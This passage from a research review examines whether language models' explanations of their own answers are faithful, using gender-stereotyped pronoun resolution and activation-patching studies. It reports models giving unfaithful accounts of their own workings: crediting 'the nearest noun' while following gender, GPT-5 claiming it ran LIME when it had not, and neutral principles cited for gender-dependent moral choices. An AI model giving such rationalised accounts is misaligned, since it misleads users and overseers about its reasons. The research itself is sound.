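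A model could similarly give "the closest noun" as its reason because that sort of reason usually accompanies such an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) draws this parallel with human confabulation (sincere but inaccurate explanations of one's own behaviour), but warns against treating models as if they thought like people.

The stocking study is open to other readings. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some participants may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Stranger than Fiction*, a philosophical paper on everyday confabulation, suggests that position might have made a pair look brighter, in which case participants who cited brightness were giving their real reason. Others may have taken the question as a request to justify their choice, much as a model might when a user asks whether "she" could be someone else. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025)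 argues that sceptics have misread the study, because introspection concerns only the process of deciding, not what causes the decision.

People can also be accurate about how they choose. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between homes or films that varied in nine ways, then report how much each feature had mattered to them. The team used the choices to estimate how much each feature had actually mattered. The correlation between each person's reported and estimated weights, which is 1 when the two rise and fall together perfectly, averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films.

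Those participants might have worked out their weights by remembering what they chose. To check this, the team showed an observer all of a person's choices and paid the observer for accurate guesses about the weights. The participants described their own choices more accurately than the observers did, which suggests they knew something about the process that the choices alone did not reveal.

The 2023 replies contain no evidence of that kind for models. A comparable test would check whether a model describes its own pronoun choices better than a second model that has seen only those choices. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues, but does not measure, that genuine introspection is unlikely because a model generates explanations by the same process as its answers, without access to information about that process. However, the activations computed for the original sentence are still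 available when the model writes its second reply, so the explanation could in principle draw on them.

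## What inside the model decides whom a pronoun refers to?

A language model links a pronoun to a person using several competing internal signals, including stereotypes about jobs. Researchers have shown this by changing a model's activations and measuring how its output changes, first in GPT-2 in 2020 and more recently in open models with up to 72 billion parameters. But no published study appears to have compared a model's stated reason for a pronoun choice with the signals that produced that choice.

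### Swapping the pronoun, then one part of the model

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applies a method from research on cause and effect to language models. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their illness. Causal mediation analysis separates the effect that passes through the aspirin from the rest of the drug's effect. In a language model, a change to the text corresponds to the drug, and one part of the model corresponds to the aspirin.

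One of their examples begins "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". If the text continues "was caring", "she" is probably the nurse, and if it continues "was screaming", "she" is probably the farmer. The team measured the odds of the continuation that goes against the stereotype:

y = P("was screaming") / P("was caring").

They then changed "she" to "he" and calculated the total effect, which is the proportional change in those odds:

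total effect = y(he) / y(she) − 1.

In an invented example, odds of 0.25 after "she" and 0.5 after "he" give a total effect of 1, meaning that the odds doubled. If the pronoun made no difference, the total effect would be 0.

To find out which parts of the model carry the effect, the team recorded the activations for both versions. They then left "she" in the text but gave one part the value it had in the "he" version. If this raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.3, the part has an indirect effect of 0.3 / 0.25 − 1 = 0.2. They also measured the effect that bypasses the part by changing the text to "he" while holding the part at its "she" value. Replacing activations from one run with those from another is now usually called activation patching.

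In the example of the nurse and the farmer, the parts were attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to the current one. Each head uses weights that determine how much information comes from each word. A head that gives "nurse" a high weight at "she" makes information about the nurse available for predicting what comes next.

The team mainly studied GPT-2, a family of models from 2019 with at most 1.6 billion parameters. On WinoBias sentences, the average total effect was 0.25 in GPT-2 small and 1.05 in the largest version. In a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights, it was 0.07, so most of the effect came from training. These averages exclude sentences where the swap had the opposite effect or only a weak one. On all 160 sentences, the averages were 0.115 for GPT-2 small and 0.660 for the largest version.

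In GPT-2 small, patching 10 attention heads had as much effect as patching all 144, partly because many of the other heads reduced the effect. The first six heads the team selected were in layers 4 and 5, near the middle of the model. One influential head attended mostly to the person who fit the stereotype, while another attended to the other person, so GPT-2 gave some weight to both.

The test measures continuations, so it does not directly show whom the model links "she" to. As Vig and colleagues point out, "he" might make "was caring" less likely regardless of whom "he" refers to. But in all versions except the smallest, most of the effect passed through the attention heads, which suggests it depended largely on how the pronoun connected to the earlier words.

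The team tested individual neurons on a simpler prompt, "The nurse said that". In one example, the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised "he" to 31.5% and lowered "she" to 2.4%. The neurons with the strongest effects were in the first layer and in the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word before any processing. Much of the association between nurses and women was therefore present before the model combined "nurse" with the rest of the sentence.

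### The same test on newer models

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on two newer small models. They compared two ways of choosing which heads to patch. One takes the heads with the strongest individual effects, while the other searches for the set with the strongest combined effect. The table shows the proportional change in the odds on WinoBias:

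| Model | Strongest individual heads (10% of all heads) | Strongest combination found (10%) | Strongest combination found (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.108 | 0.109 | 0.119 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.089 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.279 | 0.752 | 2.747 |

In GPT-2 small and Qwen3-1.7B, the two methods gave almost the same result. In Llama 3.2 1B, the individually strongest heads had much less effect than the best combination, and even less than the best of 1,000 random sets (0.322). Testing one part at a time can therefore miss parts that matter mainly in combination. The swap also affects the two newer models to very different degrees, so a result from one model doesn't reliably predict the result in another.

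Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, studied more directly how a model decides who "she" is. They gave Llama 3 8B sentences like "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", followed by "The pronoun she refers to the". The sentence makes sense only if "she" is the doctor. The team kept only the cases in which the model's bias led it to choose the wrong job.

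They then looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between the model's parts that can reproduce its answer when all other connections carry only average values. The circuits were much smaller when the method tracked the word at which each connection operated. A connection can push the model towards one answer at one word and towards the opposite answer at another, and these effects cancel out if the method adds them up across words.

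Researchers call a circuit "faithful" if it gives the same answers as the whole model, which is different from an explanation in words being faithful. The study also focused on how small a circuit could be rather than on what its parts do. Its results therefore narrow down where a biased answer comes from, but they don't provide a reason to compare with the model's own explanation.

### Three signals that can disagree

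*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when several signals point to different pronouns. In one example, a technician "thought that they had been having a bad day", and a customer "felt energetic; she had slept deeply". The model has to fill the gap in "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair". The correct pronoun is "they", because the text has already used it for the technician. But the most recent pronoun is "she", and the stereotypical pronoun for a technician is "he".

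To look for each signal, the team ran the model on two sentences and transplanted part of its activations from one run to the other. A signal may be spread over many neurons, so they first learned a rotation R that gathers it into a few coordinates. If h is the original activation, s the one from the other sentence, and m is 1 for the coordinates to swap and 0 for the rest, the new activation is

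h′ = R⁻¹[(1 − m) · Rh + m · Rs].

If the signal is in those coordinates, the swap should change the model's pronoun in a predictable way. The table shows the layer where this worked best for each signal and how often the model then gave the predicted pronoun:

| Model | Pronoun already used for the person | Most recent pronoun | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | layer 8 (78%) | layer 8 (78%) | layer 8 (74%) |
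| Gemma 2 9B | layer 10 (100%) | layer 10 (100%) | layer 15 (90%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | layer 14 (74%) | layer 14 (76%) | layer 7 (84%) |
| OLMo 2 1B | layer 12 (78%) | layer 6 (78%) | layer 2 (60%) |
| OLMo 2 7B | layer 14 (94%) | layer 16 (64%) | layer 14 (67%) |
| OLMo 2 13B | layer 10 (62%) | layer 5 (72%) | layer 10 (76%) |

The paper gives different layers for OLMo in different places, so the correct ones are uncertain. Still, all six models carried all three signals, and no single signal was the strongest in every model.

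The team also tried to predict the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" from the three signals. Each pronoun a gets a score

score(a) = w₁[a = g] + w₂[a = r] + w₃[a = s],

where g is the pronoun already used for the person, r the most recent one and s the stereotypical one. A bracket equals 1 if the two pronouns match and 0 otherwise. The weights come from fitting the formula to each model, and w₂ and w₃ can differ from pronoun to pronoun.

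Across ten models, the similarity between the predicted and actual probabilities ranged from 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 means identical. Trinley and colleagues describe this as explaining 91% to 99.5% of the models' behaviour, but the figure measures how similar two sets of probabilities are, not the share of answers the formula gets right. A high score can also be easy to reach. For OLMo 2 32B, each of the three signals scored at least 0.98 by itself.

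For Qwen2.5 7B, similarity was 0.915 with all three signals, 0.870 with only the stereotype and 0.700 with only the pronoun already used for the person. That pronoun is the only signal that reliably gives the right answer, but in most models, leaving it out made little difference to the predictions.

Removing attention heads provided more direct evidence of competition. Removing one head in Qwen2.5 7B that seemed to copy recent pronouns raised accuracy on 50 examples from 46% to 90%. In OLMo 2 1B, removing 11 heads that seemed to retrieve the pronoun attached to a job lowered accuracy from 94% to 16%, whereas removing 11 random heads lowered it by only 7 points.

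The signals for the pronoun already used in the text and for the stereotype overlapped heavily. Trinley and colleagues suggest that in both cases the model retrieves a pronoun attached to the job, either from the text or from associations learned in training. If so, it may be hard to tell from the activations whether a model used "he" for a technician because the text did or because of a stereotype.

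These models had to choose a pronoun for a known person, which is the reverse of what a model does when asked who was late. The recency signal also tracks the latest pronoun rather than the nearest noun, so it doesn't support the "closest noun" explanations from 2023. The study did not include reasoning models.

### Attention heads that connect pronouns and people

*A Circuit for Plural Reference* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2026) traces how Qwen3-1.7B chooses between a singular and a plural pronoun. After "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", the model can continue with "them" or "her". If "her bike" replaces "her sister", "them" makes little sense, because people don't usually wave at bikes. The researchers patched activations from the bike version into the sister version and measured how far the probability of "them" fell.

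Two heads in layer 23 had the strongest effect on the choice. They attended to the people the next pronoun would refer to. Before "them", they attended to both Mary and her sister, but in the bike version they attended mainly to Mary. A head in layer 17 seemed to detect whether the two people formed a group and pass this to layer 23. It attended less to the second person when "with" joined the names instead of "and". People are also less likely to use "they" for "Mary with Emma" than for "Mary and Emma".

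A head in layer 13 connected pronouns already in the text to their antecedents, attending to John at "he" and to Mary at "her". Of the parts in these studies, this head may be the most relevant to how a model reads "she" in the sentence about the doctor and the nurse. But "he" and "her" are easy to resolve here because only one person before each pronoun has the right gender. Dang and colleagues did not test whether the head would divide its attention between two women.

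Attention is also weak evidence of what a head does. Haklay and colleagues caution that a word that receives high attention may not affect the output. The team found similar heads in Qwen3-0.6B and GPT-2 medium, but they are not certain that the circuit is specific to coreference.

### Do models and people find the same references hard?

*Human-Like Anaphor Resolution in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) compared five open models with patterns from earlier experiments on human readers. The measure was surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the next word. A word with a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of 2, and one with a probability of 1/8 has 3. Researchers often use surprisal to predict reading times, because people tend to read a word more slowly when models give it a lower probability.

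In one text, a mechanic kicks a metal chair, and a later sentence refers to the chair as "the metal furniture". People read phrases like this more slowly when the antecedent is further back. All five models also showed higher surprisal at longer distances, and lower surprisal when the text's title had drawn attention to the antecedent.

People also slow down when the text mentions a similar object, such as a wooden desk, that competes with the chair. Only GPT-2 XL, the oldest and smallest of the five models, showed a matching rise in surprisal, so the other four may be less sensitive than people to competing antecedents. That would fit the AmbiCoref results, in which ambiguity made people disagree much more but hardly changed the consistency of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

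This evidence is only suggestive, because each experiment used 16 or 19 texts, too few for the team to run statistical tests, and the references were noun phrases with a clear antecedent rather than ambiguous pronouns.

### When a stereotype is a sensible guess

A model that relies on the link between nurses and women is not necessarily guessing badly. *Pronoun interpretation in Mandarin Chinese follows principles of Bayesian inference* describes a theory of how people choose a referent, based on Bayes' rule:

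P(referent | pronoun) = P(pronoun | referent) × P(referent) / Σ P(pronoun | r) × P(r),

where the sum covers every possible referent r. P(referent) is how likely the speaker is to mention that person next, and P(pronoun | referent) is how likely the speaker is to use the pronoun for that person.

The same rule can take account of gender. Suppose that 90% of nurses and 40% of doctors are women, and that the doctor and the nurse are otherwise equally likely to be the one who was late. These figures are invented. Then

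P(nurse | "she") = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.65 ≈ 0.69.

If the pronoun is "she", the nurse is the better guess and will be right about 69% of the time. If it is "he", the doctor is the better guess, with a probability of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 0.86. A reader who used these figures perfectly would switch from the nurse to the doctor when "she" became "he", just like the models that Kotek and colleagues tested. The switch shows that gender influenced the choice, but not whether the model gave it too much weight.

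One sign of too much weight would be excessive confidence. If a model treated 99% of nurses and 10% of doctors as women, it would give the nurse a probability of 0.91 instead of 0.69. Another sign would be ignoring the context. If the situation made the doctor three times as likely as the nurse to be late, the probability of the nurse would fall to

(0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43,

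and the doctor would become the better guess. GPT-4's many errors in 2023 on WinoBias sentences that went against a stereotype suggest that it sometimes gave context too little weight.

Even a sensible guess causes problems if the model doesn't present it as a guess. A model that always answers "the nurse" will be wrong every time "she" is the doctor, so every one of its errors will overlook a woman doctor. With the invented figures, an honest reply would be that the nurse is more likely because more nurses are women, but that there is about a 31% chance "she" is the doctor. The model should not attribute its answer to grammar because, as *A Bayesian Approach to German Personal and Demonstrative Pronouns* notes, no rigid rules determine what a pronoun like "she" refers to.

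The pronoun-fidelity and plural-reference studies mainly concern P(pronoun | referent), since the models had to produce a pronoun. The studies did not test whether a model combines this with the probability of each referent, as Bayes' rule requires.

### Comparing the mechanism with the stated reason

Most of these findings come from short, artificial sentences. *Beyond Patching* (2026), a November paper on finding circuits, still used 18 templates with openings such as "After the long meeting, Ronald said that". *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) reports that adding earlier context made the probabilities of "he" and "she" unstable in every model tested. A part of the model that determines the pronoun in a template may therefore matter less in a real conversation.

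Finding a part of the model that influences its output does not necessarily show how to correct a bias. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found only a weak correlation (0.33) between how much patching a part changed the output and how well intervening on that part reduced gender bias.

Comparing a mechanism with an explanation is harder still, because the model produces the explanation in a further computation. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) uses activation patching to check whether an answer and its explanation have similar internal causes. This check can't fully establish whether the stated reason is true, because an explanation could depend on the word "she" as much as the answer did and still cite a rule of grammar.

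*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to predict whether patching would change an answer, using prompts such as "Paris is the capital of". Qwen3-8B predicted its own behaviour better than other models predicted it, which suggests that a model can learn to use special access to its own workings. Without this training, models' predictions were mostly random.

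*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) comes closest to the missing comparison, but it uses multiple-choice questions instead of pronouns. Each question came with a sentence claiming that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. That sentence made three small open models pick the option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, so the cause of many answers was known. The models then had to complete "Why did you choose (X)? Because". In three of the four models tested, at most 1.8% of explanations credited the expert, and in the fourth 6.4% did.

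An explanation that doesn't mention the expert might still draw on the activations that produced the answer, or the model might make up a reason from the answer alone. Eftekharizadeh tried to tell these apart by changing activations related to the expert's choice while the model explained itself. In one model, this clearly affected the explanation's next word. But the effect was still 61% to 76% as large when Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels for the expert's choice and repeated the procedure, so most of it didn't depend on which option the expert had named.

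None of the three main models passed these checks. A fourth passed on one measure, but the real and scrambled changes differed in size, which could account for the result. Failing a check means only that the experiment found no connection, so the models' explanations may still have drawn on what caused their answers.

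## How is the faithfulness of an explanation tested, and how do models score?

Researchers test an explanation by changing the input and checking whether the model's answers change as the explanation implies. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* and found that the best models' explanations corrected about a third of an observer's wrong predictions about the models' other answers. Explanations helped much less with questions about two people, which are the most similar to questions with ambiguous pronouns. Researchers disagree about whether predicting a model's behaviour is enough to make an explanation faithful, or whether the explanation must also match the model's internal process.

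### Changing one feature

A counterfactual test changes one feature of the input, which can reveal that an explanation leaves out a cause of the answer or cites something that made no difference. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a version that inserts a word into the text. A faithful explanation should mention the word if, and only if, the word changed the answer.

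For the sentence about the doctor and the nurse, the researcher could change "she" to "he" and check whether the explanation gives gender as a reason:

| | Explanation gives gender as a reason | Explanation does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer changes with the pronoun** | Consistent with faithfulness | Leaves out a cause |
| **Answer stays the same** | Names a cause that had no effect | Consistent with faithfulness |

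The score for a whole set of sentences is the correlation between a feature's influence and its mention. If a, b, c and d are the counts in the four cells, reading across each row, the correlation is

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

Suppose that changing the pronoun changes the answer in 40 of 100 sentences. The model gives gender as a reason in 10 of those 40 and in 5 of the other 60. Then

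φ = (10 × 55 − 30 × 5) / √(40 × 60 × 15 × 85) ≈ 0.23,

where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. A model can't get a high score by blaming gender every time, because its explanations would then be the same whether or not gender mattered.

With pronouns, it can be hard to decide what counts as a mention. The explanation "'she' refers to the nearest noun" contains the word the researcher changed, but it doesn't give gender as a reason. A test that only searched for the word would wrongly count it as a mention.

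In another version of the test, the model finds the change itself. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten open models from 2024 classify film reviews and judge whether one sentence followed from another. Each model then made the smallest edit it expected to reverse its answer, and judged the edited text. Each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate.

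One prompt had the models identify the main reasons for their answer before editing. This made their explanations more plausible, because the edits fell more often on words that people had marked as evidence, but less faithful, because the edits reversed the answer less often.

If a model changes "she" to "he" and its answer then switches from the nurse to the doctor, it has found a feature that affects its choice. But it could also replace "she" with "the doctor", an equally small edit that would reverse any competent model's answer and so reveal nothing about how this model chose.

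### Removing the words that supposedly mattered

A removal test starts with an explanation that ranks parts of the input by importance. The researcher deletes the highest-ranked parts and asks the question again. If the ranking is faithful, deleting those parts should affect the answers much more than deleting the lowest-ranked ones.

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, used this test on a database task. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B had to decide whether two records described the same thing, for example when one listed a Nikon D850 camera and the other a D750. Each model gave an answer, scored the importance of each part of the records, and proposed a change that would reverse the answer.

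The team removed the 10% of parts ranked most important, then larger shares up to 90%, and plotted the accuracy of the answers at each step. The removal score is the area under that curve. A low score is better because it means accuracy fell quickly once the supposedly important parts were gone.

For comparison, the team used external attribution methods, which run the model many times on altered records and calculate which parts affect its answers. The study calls these methods "post-hoc", but they do not involve any explanation in the model's own words. This table shows the results for whole fields of a record, such as the title or price:

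| | Models' own explanations | External methods |
|---|---|---|
| Removal score (lower is better) | 0.15–0.32 | below 0.1 |
| Proposed changes that reversed the answer | 63–81% | 82–100% |

The external methods had an advantage because they found the important parts by doing much the same thing as the test. Two of them keep altering a record until the answer changes, so their proposed changes were almost certain to work, while the models had only one attempt. Still, 19% to 37% of the changes the models proposed failed to reverse their own answers, which is a weakness regardless of how the external methods scored.

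The removal score also depends on the correct answers, which Jacovi and Goldberg advise against. If a misleading detail caused a wrong answer, removing it could make the model more accurate. An explanation that correctly identified that detail as the cause would then get a worse score.

Teofili and colleagues also asked the models how they had calculated their importance scores. GPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME, an external method that requires testing many altered inputs, but several of its replies called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb and said it had not run the full algorithm. Llama described different procedures for different records. The team concluded that none of the models had run a formal algorithm, so GPT-5's usual account was itself a rationalisation. This part of the study used only 20 replies per model.

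Results from a removal test would be hard to interpret for the doctor and nurse example. Suppose a model answers that the nurse was late and explains that nurses are expected at the morning shift. If a researcher deletes "for the morning shift" and the model still names the nurse, the phrase was not necessary for its choice. But the explanation could still be partly true, because the shift and a gender stereotype might each have been enough to produce the answer. If the model instead explains that "nurse" is the nearest noun, deleting "nurse" would reveal little because it would also remove one of the two possible answers.

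### Predicting the model's other answers

Simulatability is how well an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related inputs. The observer, a person or another model, is given a question and the model's answer, then predicts the model's answer to a related question, both with and without the explanation.

Let A₀ be the observer's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it. Mayne and colleagues define the normalized simulatability gain as

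NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

This is the share of the possible improvement in the observer's predictions that the explanation delivers. It is 1 if the predictions become perfect, 0 if the explanation doesn't help, and negative if the explanation makes them worse.

Suppose a model that follows the gender stereotype has answered "the nurse" to "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late". An observer tries to predict its answers to the other three versions of the sentence:

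| Related sentence | Model's answer | Prediction if told "the nearest noun" | Prediction if told "nurses are usually women" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse phoned doctor, "she" | nurse | doctor | nurse |
| Doctor phoned nurse, "he" | doctor | nurse | doctor |
| Nurse phoned doctor, "he" | doctor | doctor | doctor |

An observer who guesses without an explanation will be right half the time, so A₀ = 0.5. The "nearest noun" explanation leads to one correct prediction out of three:

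NSG = (1/3 − 1/2) / (1 − 1/2) = −1/3.

The explanation about nurses leads to three correct predictions, so its NSG is 1.

The result depends on which related sentences the researcher chooses. If the model had explained that the junior person is more likely to be late, that explanation would correctly predict "the nurse" in the other "she" sentence. Only the "he" sentences would show that the model was following something else.

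### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs of questions

Mayne and colleagues tested models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, all released in 2025. The questions came from seven datasets. Six required a prediction about a person, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave. The seventh contained dilemmas about self-driving cars.

In the six prediction datasets, the related question described another real entry that differed in at most two features. Using real entries avoided the impossible cases that researchers can create by changing one feature at a time, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. Five models acted as observers, and the team averaged their results.

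Every model's explanations helped. For GPT-5.2, the observers' accuracy rose from 72.50% to 82.05%, so the NSG was 9.55 / 27.50, or 34.7%. The scores for all 18 models ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%:

| Family | Models, from smallest to largest | NSG (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | 11.0, 15.8, 24.2, 29.2, 33.9, 35.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 17.5, 36.5, 33.7, 34.9 |
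| GPT-5 | nano, mini, 5.2 | 32.8, 34.3, 34.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku, Sonnet, Opus | 26.8, 33.8, 28.4 |
| Gemini 3 | Flash, Pro | 30.8, 28.4 |

Model size made a large difference to scores among the smallest models but little among larger ones. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, scored highest, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The results also depended on the observer. The two strongest observers, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, were right about 78% and 79% of the time without explanations and gained only about 5 points from them. Explanations therefore corrected about a quarter of their errors (an NSG of 23% to 24%), compared with 33% to 36% for the other three observers.

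The average NSG was 42.8% for questions about diabetes but only 6.0% for the self-driving car dilemmas. In the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations misled the observers so often that its NSG was −30.4%.

Another test used BBQ questions that resemble the one about the doctor and the nurse. In one, a professor and a truck driver are raising money for a community center, and the model has to say who is incompetent or that it can't answer. The NSG was 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, far below their scores of about 35% in the main test. These questions are a better guide to pronoun explanations than the medical questions are, because they involve two people and a possible stereotype, although they aren't about ambiguous pronouns.

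*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) reports similarly low scores on BBQ for newer open models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. Their NSG was between 0.6% and 10.2%, so their explanations seemed almost uninformative. But the explanations seemed fairly faithful on another test, where the same models scored 0.62 to 0.78. That test measures how well each concept's influence on the answer matches the influence the explanation implies. The results may differ because an explanation can name the right concepts without making clear what the model would answer if they changed.

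*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) also found that faithfulness measures disagree substantially, enough to affect which explanations rank as the most faithful. A single score is therefore weak evidence that a model's explanations are faithful.

### A principle that depended on gender

In one of the dilemmas, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. It can continue into a barrier, killing four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that staying on course is generally better than swerving into pedestrians. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

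Claude Opus 4.5 also reversed its choice, after citing a principle against actively causing harm. In both versions, both models chose the option that killed the men. Their stated principles apply equally to both versions, as "the closest noun" did in the 2023 pronoun replies. Each model answered each version only once, and the researchers picked this case as an illustration, so it does not show how often such reversals happen.

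Mayne and colleagues counted the cases in which all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. This happened in about 6% to 15% of cases for the ten models they list. They call these explanations highly misleading, but the count includes predictions that the observers would have got wrong without the explanation.

These failures rarely involved protected characteristics. In the income questions, they were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. The researchers suggest that the models mostly had trouble explaining how they used relevant features, rather than hiding a social bias. This explanation may not hold for pronouns, where the 2023 models often made choices that followed gender but gave other reasons for them.

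### Does the explanation have to come from the same model?

Any sensible explanation might help an observer, even if it had nothing to do with how the model chose. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The NSG fell in all five families, least for Gemma 3 (1.7 points) and most for GPT-5 (4.3 points). The researchers take this as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves.

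The difference is small, however. For GPT-5 models, the NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models. Across the five families, explanations from other models provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of the improvement did not require knowledge of the particular model.

The explanations helped partly by correcting the observers' bias, which was to predict too often that the model's answer would change. When the answer stayed the same, the observer gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without the explanation and 18.2% with it.

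The study also does not isolate post-hoc explanations, because the models sometimes gave the explanation before the answer.

### People and models as observers

People seem to gain less from explanations than models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. For example, they might be told its answer to whether a cheetah could outrun a car, then predict its answer for a sports car. Explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5%.

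But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Seeing each question a second time may have contributed, and a convincing explanation that conveys little about the model would also raise confidence. Language models acting as observers gained far more accuracy, about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Results with model observers may therefore overstate how much explanations help people.

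Model observers can also succeed without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict how a classifier would label texts, such as biographies of people in different professions. On several datasets, the observers were right more than 70% of the time with no explanations or examples, apparently because they worked out the labels themselves. Two explanation methods got identical scores on the same set of biographies, even though one linked "dentist" to words about teeth and the other linked it to "Scholarship" and "Professor".

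When the researchers hid the category names, the observers needed the explanations more. But the best "explanation" then just revealed the hidden names, without describing how the classifier worked.

Mayne and colleagues' design limits both problems. It subtracts what the observer could predict without the explanation, and it shows the original answer in both conditions, so an explanation can't score higher just by revealing that answer. But in a pronoun test, an observer familiar with gender stereotypes might predict the switch from nurse to doctor without the explanation, in which case even a completely faithful explanation would add little.

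### Are these tests suitable for explanations in words?

*From Plausible to Actionable* argues that the existing tests do not suit explanations that language models write about themselves. Many of the tests rely on the assumption that a model that reasons the same way will give the same answer, but language models can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. The tests also rely on the assumption that similar inputs lead to similar answers unless the reasoning changes, but deleting a comma can change a model's answer.

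The paper also objects that removal tests assume that each part of the input contributes separately and that removing an important part will affect the answer. But a model may still call a review positive after the researcher deletes every word that expresses an opinion, because it falls back on what it learned in training.

These are good reasons to design the tests carefully, but they do not make testing pointless. Mayne and colleagues measured the effect of randomness by having two models answer the questions repeatedly. An observer who always predicted each model's most common answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The real observers reached only about 35%, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall. To allow for sensitivity to wording, a researcher could compare the effect of changing "she" to "he" with the effect of trivial edits,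 such as deleting a comma.

*From Plausible to Actionable* also concedes that if an answer stays the same when its supposed cause is removed, this may show that the explanation is unfaithful. The paper deliberately does not discuss simulatability, so most of its objections concern the counterfactual and removal tests. It proposes judging explanations by whether they help people make decisions and act. But it adds that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so its proposal still requires a way to test faithfulness.

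Researchers can also check how well the tests themselves work. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) measures how often a test scores a faithful explanation higher than an unfaithful one. It uses models that researchers have edited, so the researchers know which explanation is faithful. For example, they could edit a model to always match a pronoun to the nearest noun. A good test should then give the explanation "it is the nearest noun" a higher score than "it is the subject".

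### Is predicting behaviour enough?

The main disagreement is about what faithfulness means. Mayne and colleagues consider an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses "explanation" to mean a claim about behaviour that experiments can check, not a description of the model's internal computation.

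One of their examples shows why such claims are useful. When Gemma 3 27B explained code containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min", it misstated the range of numbers the function could return in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. A programmer can act on the explanation that the names misled the model without knowing anything about its activations.

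Jacovi and Goldberg's definition is stricter because it requires an explanation to reflect the model's actual reasoning process. Some researchers who use behavioural tests accept this distinction. The explanations in Hong and Roth's study helped observers, but Hong and Roth do not claim that the explanations are faithful to GPT-4's internal process. Kalyvas and colleagues say that successful edits provide useful evidence of what a model relies on, but not direct access to its reasoning.

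*Position* (2026) describes a test that does involve the internal process. A user might ask a model which of its layers retrieves the location of Paris. Researchers could then patch the layer it names with activations from a prompt about Rome and check whether the model's answer changes from France to Italy.

The argument for requiring an internal match is that different processes can produce the same answers to every question in a test, as relying on seniority and relying on a gender stereotype do for the two "she" sentences. More varied questions make this less likely but can't rule it out.

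But information about a model's internals is not necessarily more helpful. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools for interpreting another model's activations and asked it to predict whether changing a prompt would change that model's behaviour. Its predictions were no more accurate with any of the tools than when it read only the conversation. The tools' output usually described both the changed feature and the behaviour, but rarely linked them. When changing the feature did change the behaviour, one tool's output explicitly described the feature as the cause only 0.6% of the time.

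When a model explains how it interpreted an ambiguous pronoun, the right test of faithfulness depends on the explanation. If the explanation is that the model chose the nurse because of the word "she", changing the pronoun tests this directly. Checking an explanation that the model considered both people and judged the nurse more likely would require evidence from its activations.

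## Do reasoning before the answer and training make explanations more faithful?

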